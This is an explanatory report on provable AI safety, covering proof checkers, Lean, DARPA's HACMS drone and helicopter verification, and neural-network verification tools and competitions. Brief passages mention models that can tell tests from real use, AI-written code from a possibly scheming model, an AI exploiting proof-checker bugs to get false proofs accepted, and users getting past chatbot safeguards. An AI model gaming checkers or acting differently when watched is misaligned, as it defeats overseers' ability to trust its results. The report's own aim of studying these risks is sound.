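# Research Programmes and Organizations Pursuing Provable AI Safety

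## What it means to prove an AI system safe, and who works on it

Provable AI safety research aims to show by mathematical proof, rather than by testing alone, that an AI system, or the software and machinery around it, stays within stated limits. It grew out of formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a stated requirement in every case covered by the mathematical model of the system. Engineers first applied formal verification to systems such as compilers, operating systems and aircraft controllers. Since about 2017, a growing number of groups have tried to extend it to neural networks, code written by AI, and physical systems that contain AI. Government research agencies, universities, nonprofits and companies all take part.

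Most of what developers know about the safety of their models comes from testing. They question a model, hire people to attack it, and fix whatever fails. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing can promise little, since testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release and users still got around its safety precautions within a day. Test results are also informative only if the inputs a system meets in use resemble those in the test, and this assumption fails when a model can tell the two apart. A proof covers every input rather than the finite number covered by a test, as Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization*, but somebody must first write down exactly what the system is supposed to do.

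### The parts of a safety proof

Suppose a hospital wants a delivery robot that never runs into anybody. The system is the robot with its software, perhaps including a neural network that spots people. The specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do, which here is that the robot must stop before it touches a person. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment. Its assumptions might be that the robot travels at no more than 2 metres per second, starts to brake half a second after a person comes within range, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, and that people walk at no more than 2 metres per second.

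A proof follows from these figures. The robot travels 1 metre before the brakes engage and, by the formula v²/2a, another 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking. It stops after 1.5 seconds, in which time a person can cover 3 metres. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 5 metres, so a robot that reacts as soon as anyone comes within 6 metres always stops with at least a metre to spare. The proof holds for every path the person could take at up to 2 metres per second, so it doesn't require predicting where they will walk. Trial runs could not cover all these paths, because there are infinitely many. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in this way, as a set of possible behaviours, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

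This world model does not cover a running child, a wet floor, a person who steps out of a doorway 3 metres ahead, or a person the neural network fails to detect, so the proof does not apply in these cases. The calculation can, however, account for the possibility of error in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100,000 steps.

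The last part is the verifier (or checker), a program that decides whether a system meets its specification or checks evidence that it does. Four lines of arithmetic hardly need one, but real proofs can run to millions of lines.

### Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

A proof certificate is evidence that a specification holds. It is hard to find, but a small program can check it easily. Similarly, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, even if you don't trust the person who supplied the factors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check a proof certificate. People then need to understand only the checker, not the system or the proof.

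This makes it possible to let an untrusted AI search for a proof. The AI writes its proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, software that checks each step of a proof written by a person or an AI. A small part of the software, called the trusted kernel, does the checking and must itself be correct. Even if a model guesses, hallucinates or tries to deceive, the kernel will reject any proof with an invalid step.

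In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, used this arrangement to produce the largest Lean proof yet. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents worked largely on their own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, proving the theorem by way of 29,500 smaller ones. Nobody has to read all those lines, because Lean checked the proof, which assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic (2026) also lists two external checkers, Comparator and nanoda. Comparator also confirmed that the statement Claude had proved matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. Without that step, a prover could prove an easier statement and call it Fermat's Last Theorem.

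The same division of labour works for machines. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a programme at the British government research agency ARIA, gives the example of Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system such as a power grid settles down after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take, so the system must approach the desired state. Finding such a function by hand may be hopeless for a grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI can search for one, and a small checker can then test whether the conditions hold.

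Everything now depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found that Lean's kernel was unsound. According to the release note in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), a maliciously written program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one, even when the user also ran Comparator. The separately written checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's maintainers fixed the kernel and promised more work on independent checkers. A mathematician would be unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but an AI that keeps searching for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find one. Using several independent checkers helps because a false proof must then exploit a bug in each one.

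### A sorting program that sorts nothing

A sound checker can certify a useless program. For example, the specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers might require only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to be out of order. The proof is valid and takes about a line.

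The fix is to add "and contains the same items as the input". F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for the verification language F*, first expresses this as "a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input", and notes that this is weak when a number occurs more than once, because a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass. The full requirement is that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input. Together with the requirement of order, this allows exactly one correct output for every list. The specification still does not limit running time, so a program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one also satisfies it, though on a list of 30 numbers it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

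Experts make the same mistake. Lahiri describes a specification that the AI model GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", even though an empty list always satisfies it. An automated method caught the error by replacing correct outputs with altered ones and checking whether the specification rejected them. The fix was to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

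A proof is only as good as its specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, uses engineers' distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof answers only the first question. Lahiri argues that only the user can answer the second, since what the user meant exists only in the user's head. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, makes a similar point, that what remains for people is the part that depends on "intent, taste, and knowing what you actually want". As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and wants people to focus their scarce attention there. People may fail to do so, and *AxDafny* (2026), which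 presents an AI tool for writing proved code, warns of misplaced confidence when a specification is incomplete or differs from what the user intended.

Lean FRO (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but this one passed zlib's test suite as well. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent look for bugs in the code, after removing the theorems so that the agent would not know anything had been proved. In more than 105 million trial runs, the agent found no memory faults in the application code, a remarkable result for software of this kind. It found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, about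 which nobody had proved anything. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) classifies such failures into three kinds: the proof is invalid, the proved property is the wrong one, or an assumption is false. Invalid proofs are by far the rarest, though Lean's kernel bug could have caused one. The empty list is an example of a wrong property, and the runtime bug is an example of a false assumption.

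### Three meanings of provable AI safety

People use "proving an AI system safe" to describe three quite different kinds of work. The oldest in modern AI is neural network verification, which means proving that a trained network's outputs stay within stated limits for all inputs in a given region. A typical specification requires the network to give the same answer for a photograph of a stop sign and for every image whose pixels each differ from it by no more than some small amount. University groups do most of this work, often with defence money. It treats the network as a mathematical function and usually involves no model of the surrounding world. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without such a model, one can prove relations between inputs and outputs, but not between inputs and outcomes such as somebody getting hurt.

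A second line of work proves properties of the code a network writes, rather than of the network itself. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) introduced the name "vericoding" for having an AI write a program together with a machine-checkable proof that the program meets its specification. Companies and nonprofits are the most active here, because people already want reliable software and the checkers already exist. The zlib rewrite is an example. Such a proof doesn't show whether the model that wrote the code is honest or scheming, but it makes that question matter less for that one program.

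The most ambitious aim is to prove limits on what a whole system containing AI can do in the world, as with the hospital robot. Examples from Dalrymple and colleagues include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a data centre that blocks unauthorised computation. Working at the level of the whole system can help with a self-driving car, because a usable specification can require that the car not hit anyone. There is no such specification for a correct vision network, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A simpler backup controller can also take over the car when conditions leave the range that the world model covers. The main backers of this work have been government programmes and a loose coalition of academics who call their approach guaranteed safe AI.

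None of the three amounts to a proof that a large language model will behave well in general. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. They named narrower targets for formal proof: the code AI writes, the software scaffolding around a model, and the measures that contain it.

### What each kind of institution can do

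Cost was the obstacle to formal verification for most of its history. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the American verification company Galois, jokes that the dominant method was "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students". Proofs took a few very able people several years, and few projects could justify the expense. AI is making proofs cheaper, but the theory, the tools and the first convincing demonstrations still need funding.

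A government research programme can spend heavily for a few years on something no customer has asked for, order separate teams to make their parts fit together, and insist on a trial with real equipment. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, whose verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter built to carry a crew. ARIA accordingly looks for capabilities unlikely to appear without its intervention. Its programme is funded only from mid-2024 to late 2027, and Ammann lists how to maintain the programme's free software after that as an open question.

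A focused research organization is a nonprofit that funders set up for a few years, with its own staff, to build and maintain one piece of shared scientific infrastructure. Universities reward new papers, and hardly anyone gets a professorship for documentation or bug fixes. A company might do that work but would have reason to favour its own products. The Lean FRO, founded in July 2023 on this model, pays engineers to make Lean faster, easier to use and better documented. It is funded by philanthropists and, more recently, by companies that depend on Lean. It is meant to be temporary, and part of its mission is to find a way for Lean to support itself.

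An academic competition is inexpensive to run and settles arguments that papers cannot, because research groups otherwise choose problems on which their own tools do well. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has run since 2020, gives every tool the same networks, specifications and time limits, and deducts points for wrong answers. If one tool declares a property proved and another produces a counterexample, one of them has a bug. But a competition rewards progress only on the problems it includes, and the organizers have to choose problems that current tools have some chance of solving.

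A company can apply proofs to products that people use, and keep doing so for as long as it is profitable. According to the Lean FRO's history of the language, Amazon has deployed verified privacy software in its data-sharing service AWS Clean Rooms, and Microsoft verifies cryptographic algorithms it uses in production. The leading AI companies also have models and computing power that nobody else can match. The Fermat proof, for example, used about six billion tokens of output from a model that Anthropic had not released. But what a company proves depends on what its customers will buy. It may also keep the code and the specification secret, in which case an outsider who hears that a product is "formally verified" cannot tell what was proved or whether the specification fully describes what the product should do.

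## DARPA's HACMS programme and its verified drone and helicopter software, 2012–2017

By 2009 two teams had proved that practical software met its specification, at a cost few other projects could afford. One was the Australian group behind seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system. It has full control of the machine, and everything else runs on top of it. The group used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows.

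According to Ammann, this took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or some 340 lines per person-year. The group's own account, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, gives about 25 person-years, including research on new tools, and notes that the proof covers only 7,500 of the lines. Heiser (2009), one of the developers, put the cost at $6 million, which is about $650 per line of the microkernel, or $800 per line covered by the proof. Heiser also estimated that building such a kernel traditionally, without a proof, takes four to six person-years, so the proof multiplied the effort at least fourfold. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification found another 144.

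The other team built CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into assembly code and comes with a proof that the translation preserves their meaning. Ammann says this took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), relying on a 2006 paper, gives three person-years and 42,000 lines of code and proof together. It also describes John Regehr's 2011 report of 325 bugs in C compilers, found by feeding them random programs. The bugs in CompCert were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time revealed no bugs in the verified part.

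### A programme built around attackers

These two results gave DARPA enough confidence to start the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in 2012. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, conceived it and was one of its managers. Researchers had already shown they could take over an ordinary car by telephoning it. HACMS aimed to produce vehicle software free of the bugs that hackers commonly exploit, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

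DARPA budgeted $8.25 million for HACMS in fiscal year 2012 and planned $16.1 million for 2013. A later budget document, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015), lists $23.9 million for 2014, $24 million for 2015 and a request of $34.5 million for 2016. These figures total about $107 million, though some of that was planned or requested rather than spent.

The programme paired an open vehicle that every researcher could take apart with a restricted one. Engineers with access to the restricted vehicle then applied the same methods to it. The air team used a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Other teams worked on ground vehicles, including an American-built car.

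A separate "red team" of professional attackers tested every vehicle before the work began and again after each of three 18-month phases. Draper Laboratory led the team, Assured Information Security carried out most of the break-in attempts, and Oxford University built analysis tools. The attackers had all the source code and documents, so no defence could depend on keeping the design secret. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they took part in design meetings. The rules excluded radio jamming, hardware flaws and, at first, any attack that needed physical access.

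The red team quickly broke into the unmodified vehicles. While the quadcopter was in the air, they made it stop accepting its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team broke into the helicopter within an hour and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

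### What the engineers proved and what they left alone

The Little Bird's mission computer, which communicates with the ground station, originally ran 87,000 lines of C++. Fully verifying that program alone at seL4's rate would have taken about 250 person-years. Fisher and colleagues concluded that the sensible question was which software is worth verifying, and the air team proved different properties for different parts.

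| Part | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the mission computer | seL4, with a proof that it meets its specification | seL4 |
| Operating system of the flight computer | eChronos, formally verified | VxWorks, a commercial product without a proof |
| Flight-control code | All rewritten in Ivory, a memory-safe language | Outer control loop and input/output rewritten in Ivory |
| Camera software | Ordinary Linux program, unverified | Third-party software, unverified |

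Ivory, a language made by Galois, generates C code but leaves out the features of C that cause most security bugs. For example, it has no pointer arithmetic, and its arrays have a fixed length. A program written in Ivory cannot write outside its own memory, but it can still contain control errors that crash the aircraft. DARPA's retrospective, *HACMS*, describes about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code as rewritten "with formal methods", but most of those lines have this weaker guarantee rather than a proof like seL4's.

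The team proved three properties of the quadcopter as a whole: its code is memory-safe, it ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication, and it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The last property does not guarantee that messages will arrive, because an attacker could jam the radio.

### How a verified microkernel protects unverified software

A computer's kernel controls which memory and devices each program can reach. In the seL4 kernel, a program can use an object, such as a stretch of memory or a channel to another program, only if it holds a "capability" for that object. The capability also specifies what the program may do with the object. The developers proved that no program can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, or change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change. Both theorems hold whatever the program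 does, even if an attacker wrote it.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues show in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* how this protects the quadcopter. Its camera and Wi-Fi software run on Linux inside one compartment of the mission computer. A small cryptography component in another compartment checks each message from the ground station. Only this component has a channel to the driver that passes commands to the flight computer.

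An attacker who takes over Linux completely can wreck the video and send rubbish to the cryptography component, but cannot read the cryptographic keys, because Linux holds no capability for the memory where they are stored. The attacker also cannot command the motors, because the only route to them runs through a component that forwards nothing without valid authentication. Safe flight therefore depends on the microkernel, the cryptography component and a correct assignment of capabilities, and no longer on Linux being free of bugs. A running system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand, so a tool called CAmkES generates the assignment from a diagram of the system and produces a proof that the assignment matches the diagram.

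Engineers can move an existing vehicle's software onto seL4 in steps. They first run all the old software unchanged in a single virtual machine on seL4. This step alone adds no security. Then they split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrite the critical pieces to run directly on seL4 and leave the rest in virtual machines. Boeing engineers who were not specialists in formal verification did most of this work on the Little Bird.

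The isolation argument does not depend on the isolated software's purpose, so it would apply equally to a neural network. But isolation only limits what a component can reach; it does not ensure that the component's output is correct. If the helicopter navigates by its camera, a hijacked camera can still send false positions, and Klein and colleagues say the mission software must check the data it receives.

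### What the red team tried and found

After the first phase, the red team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, and failed. A DARPA penetration tester said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

In the second phase, the attackers started with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment. After six weeks, they had not broken out of it on either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight, and the camera program failed but the aircraft kept flying. The Little Bird also flew with its new software, 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

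For the final demonstration, in February 2017, the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard. One attack came from an infected USB device, of the kind a maintenance worker might plug in. Another came from malicious code in the camera software, which tried to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace, but the helicopter stayed on course.

Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the air team, said they had proofs that their systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit (Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). DARPA's retrospective states that nobody has hacked the system to this day.

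The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more qualified. It credits HACMS with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but states that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft crossed a boundary that its geofencing software should have enforced, because the specification did not match what people meant by staying inside the fence. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly, and a proof based on the wrong deceleration cannot guarantee that a vehicle will stop in time. Radio communications also had weaknesses, which the programme had largely ruled out of scope early on. Non-expert engineers sometimes misused the verification tools and believed they had guarantees that they did not have.

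Working by hand, the red team had also found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The replayed message is still well formed and may pass authentication, so a proof that the vehicle rejects unauthenticated messages does not necessarily rule out such an attack.

The accounts are compatible if the claim is limited to what Cofer and colleagues reported in 2018. They wrote that the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, and they quoted its finding of no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. The attacks that HACMS set out to prevent failed, but Draper Laboratory's findings contradict the broader "unhackable" claim.

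### Where the proofs stopped

HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct. The original proof of seL4 also relied on the compiler, assembly code and boot code being correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but only for one family of ARM processors. Klein and colleagues say the full set of proofs covered only that family at the time. seL4 also ran on Intel chips like the one in the Little Bird's original mission computer, but without those proofs. The theorems about secrecy do not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another by measuring how long operations take.

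The team also did not combine its separate proofs about the microkernel, its configuration and the quadcopter as a whole into one end-to-end theorem about a vehicle's security. The step from "the microkernel isolates these components" to "an attacker cannot steer the helicopter" remained an informal argument. Klein and colleagues thought a complete theorem feasible, but warned that their method is less useful when security depends on many or large trusted components. Collision avoidance is therefore a harder case than command authentication, because no arrangement of isolated components can guarantee it.

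The labour needed for verification was the other limit. Fisher and colleagues list a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) of 2,000 lines that took one person-year to build and verify. seL4 had about five times as much code and took 13 person-years, not counting the work on tools. Two projects are too few to establish a rule, and seL4 was the more finished product, but there is reason to expect proof effort to grow faster than code size, because the parts of a microkernel depend on one another and a proof about one part has to take account of the others. When the seL4 developers added a feature that changed less than 5 per cent of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year. There were also few people to do such work. A 2006 study put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000.

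### What became of HACMS

The air team published its models, software and tools as open source. DARPA later let hackers at the DEF CON security conference attack the quadcopter. They could break into its camera software but could not get from there to the flight controls, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. DARPA also reports applying the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act, Congress required the Pentagon to study the programme's methods.

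Many of the people who worked on HACMS stayed in the field. The seL4 group moved on to another DARPA programme, CASE, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, and Fisher later took a post at ARIA. In *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, DARPA still presents HACMS as the proof of concept for its work on formal methods. Ammann cites HACMS as the real-world demonstration behind ARIA's cybersecurity call, which also sets verification teams against a red team with full access to their work.

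HACMS is a good precedent in some respects, because its tests used real aircraft and well-informed attackers, and the engineers who rebuilt the helicopter were the kind a defence company already employs. It is a weaker precedent for how much work new proofs take, because it started with a microkernel that others had already spent some 25 person-years building and verifying, and it left much of the remaining software unproved. Ammann's case for going further depends on AI greatly reducing the work of finding proofs, which HACMS did not test.

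## Academic groups that prove properties of neural networks, 2017–2026

The HACMS engineers verified programs that people had written. A neural network's code reveals much less about its behaviour. The code repeats a few kinds of arithmetic, and the behaviour depends on the network's parameters, the thousands or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can read these numbers and see what the network will do. University groups have therefore built verifiers that take a network and a specification, and either prove that the network meets the specification or find an input that violates it.

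An early landmark was *Reluplex* (2017), in which Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University checked 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, including the speed and course of the aircraft and of any intruder, and picks one of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. Among other things, the team proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course.

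Each network has 300 ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Earlier specialised tools had handled 10 or 20. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities, cannot handle a function that bends at zero, so Reluplex extends it. While searching for an input that violates the specification, Reluplex lets some units temporarily have the wrong output and corrects them one at a time. It splits a unit into a positive case and a zero case only when it has to.

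Some of the ACAS Xu problems took days, and a few never finished. Researchers still use the problems as a test, and they give the clearest measure of progress. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, though on newer hardware. The property holds in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found inputs for which the network gives advice the specification forbids.

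Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that solutions are easy to check but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. The best-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions with three parts each. A small ReLU network can compute whether a given choice satisfies the list, so a tool that can always decide whether the network's output ever reaches 1 can also solve 3-SAT. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester has built a set of test problems this way. Manino knows which lists are satisfiable, so the problems can be used to check a verifier's answers.

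It is still unknown whether every problem in the family has a fast algorithm, which is the P versus NP question. Researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so lower bounds that assumed it are no longer supported. The NP-completeness proof still holds because it never used the hypothesis. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically make verifiers faster, because translating a network into a 3-SAT problem can make the problem much larger.

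### How a verifier proves a bound

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The specification is that y never exceeds 3.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each step. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent. They can never both output 2, since the first would need x₂ = 1 and the second x₂ = −1.

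A verifier can instead split the problem into cases according to whether each unit is active (its input is positive) or inactive (it outputs zero). In each case the network is a linear function, whose maximum is easy to find.

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
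| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

Since y is at most 2 in all four cases, it never exceeds 3.

Linear bound propagation proves the same thing without any cases. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1, the line that joins the function's values at the two ends. Adding the lines for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

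The method succeeds where interval arithmetic failed because it keeps the formula in terms of the inputs, so x₂ cancels out.

Now suppose the specification is y ≤ 2.5. It is true, but the lines above cannot prove it, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. It might start with whether the first unit is active. If the unit is inactive, y is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so the specification holds. If the unit is active, the bound is x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. The verifier therefore splits this case on the second unit and gets y ≤ 2 both times. The proof needs three cases instead of the four combinations of active and inactive units. This procedure, called branch and bound, computes a quick-to-compute bound for each case and splits only the cases that the bound does not settle.

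The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two techniques, and the Greek letters refer to numbers that it adjusts to tighten its bounds. A verifier also needs a line below each ReLU, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. The tool searches for the values of α that give the best final bound, much as training searches for good parameters. The β values weight the facts that each split adds. For example, when the first unit is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, and β determines how much this fact counts in the bound. The arithmetic is the same for every case, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of cases at once.

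Two units give up to four cases, and n units give up to 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Verifiers can cope because most units never switch within the region of inputs under study. If a unit's input always lies between 1 and 3, for example, the unit is always active and doesn't need to be split into two cases. The difficulty therefore depends largely on how many units are undecided, meaning they are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. This number grows as the region grows. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University use this in Relusplitter, a tool that makes a network harder to verify by adding undecided units without changing the function it computes.

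### The groups, their shared formats and their funding

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen verifiers. Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads the work on α,β-CROWN. Guy Katz, now at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Clark Barrett at Stanford develop Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. ThanhVu Nguyen's group makes NeuralSAT, which borrows a technique from logic solvers. When a case is impossible, NeuralSAT works out why and avoids other cases that fail for the same reason. PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, CORA from the Technical University of Munich and NNV from Vanderbilt University all compute the set of outputs a network can produce, describing it with more flexible shapes than the boxes of interval arithmetic.

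Two file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the specification, make these tools comparable. The first version of VNN-LIB had no official parser, so every group wrote its own, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the community's mailing list, vnn-list, in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks, or one network applied to several inputs. For example, a user can require that a larger input never produce a smaller output.

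The groups meet each July at the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), usually alongside a large conference on computer-aided verification. SAIV grew out of a workshop series, so its *2nd CfP* (2026) calls the 2026 Lisbon meeting the ninth, while the proceedings, *AI Verification* (2026), call it the third. The organizers accepted 17 full papers and 4 competition papers from 34 submissions. The symposium covers applying formal methods to AI and using AI in formal methods.

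Public research agencies provide most of the funding that the competition's organizers acknowledge. Ladner and colleagues list grants from the US National Science Foundation, the US Air Force, the German Research Foundation and a DARPA programme by grant number, without amounts. The National Science Foundation also has a programme for such research, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Private money has played a smaller part. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) acknowledges a gift from the Lu Jin Family Foundation, and in 2026 the companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for computing. MathWorks sells MATLAB, which CORA and NNV require.

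### How the competition works

The competition, VNN-COMP, starts each February with a call for participation. In spring, tool developers and outsiders propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours. Companies also take part; Collins Aerospace, for example, contributed networks that predict an aircraft component's remaining working life. The tool developers then vote, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them choose it. The rest enter the extended track.

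Developers may tune their tools to each benchmark, but they must fix the settings before they see the final problems. In July they submit scripts that install and run the tools without human help. The organizers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of about equal price, and each team chooses either a machine with a graphics processor or one with many ordinary processor cores.

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that a machine cost about $3 an hour in 2022. The time limits in 2026 totalled 147.5 hours, so a full run of one tool would cost at most about $440 at that price. Ladner and colleagues still describe the cost of running so many tools and benchmarks as high, and have published the evaluation software so that teams can test on their own machines first.

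A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score only if more than 93.75 per cent of its guesses are correct. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score proportionally, except that a tool with negative points scores zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

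NeuralSAT finished fourth overall in 2026, but would have finished third if it had returned "unknown" in the 94 cases it got wrong. It made 86 of these errors on a benchmark of 1,080 small text classifiers and the other 8 on another benchmark. On the text classifiers, its 963 correct answers earned 9,630 points, but the penalty for its wrong answers was 12,900 points, so it scored zero.

Contestants also propose many of the competition's benchmarks, a weakness that is hard to avoid in a small field. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed 7 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and several organizers enter tools of their own. There are some safeguards. The problems, results and scoring scripts are public, and the α,β-CROWN team usually leaves out problems that its own basic method can already solve. The team's tool did not come first on three of those seven benchmarks.

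### Results from 2020 to 2026

The first International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in 2020, was a friendly trial without a winner. Eight teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors, so their running times weren't comparable. The organizers introduced common hardware and formats in 2021, and α,β-CROWN has won every year since. VeriNet came second in 2021 and MN-BaB in 2022. In 2024, PyRAT came second and Marabou third (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). NeuralSAT came last in 2024 and second in 2025.

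The methods have converged. In 2020 every team used ordinary processors. By 2022 the top three all used graphics processors and branch and bound, and Ladner and colleagues found that the top tools used the same combination in 2026. That year 11 teams entered 13 tools. The table gives their results on the 3,373 regular-track problems. The last column also counts violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample.

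| Place | Tool | Institution | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA-List | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | Technical University of Munich | 1,776 (53%) | 1 |
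| 7 | Bright | University of Kent | 2,048 (61%) | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | Vanderbilt University | 1,677 (50%) | 0 |
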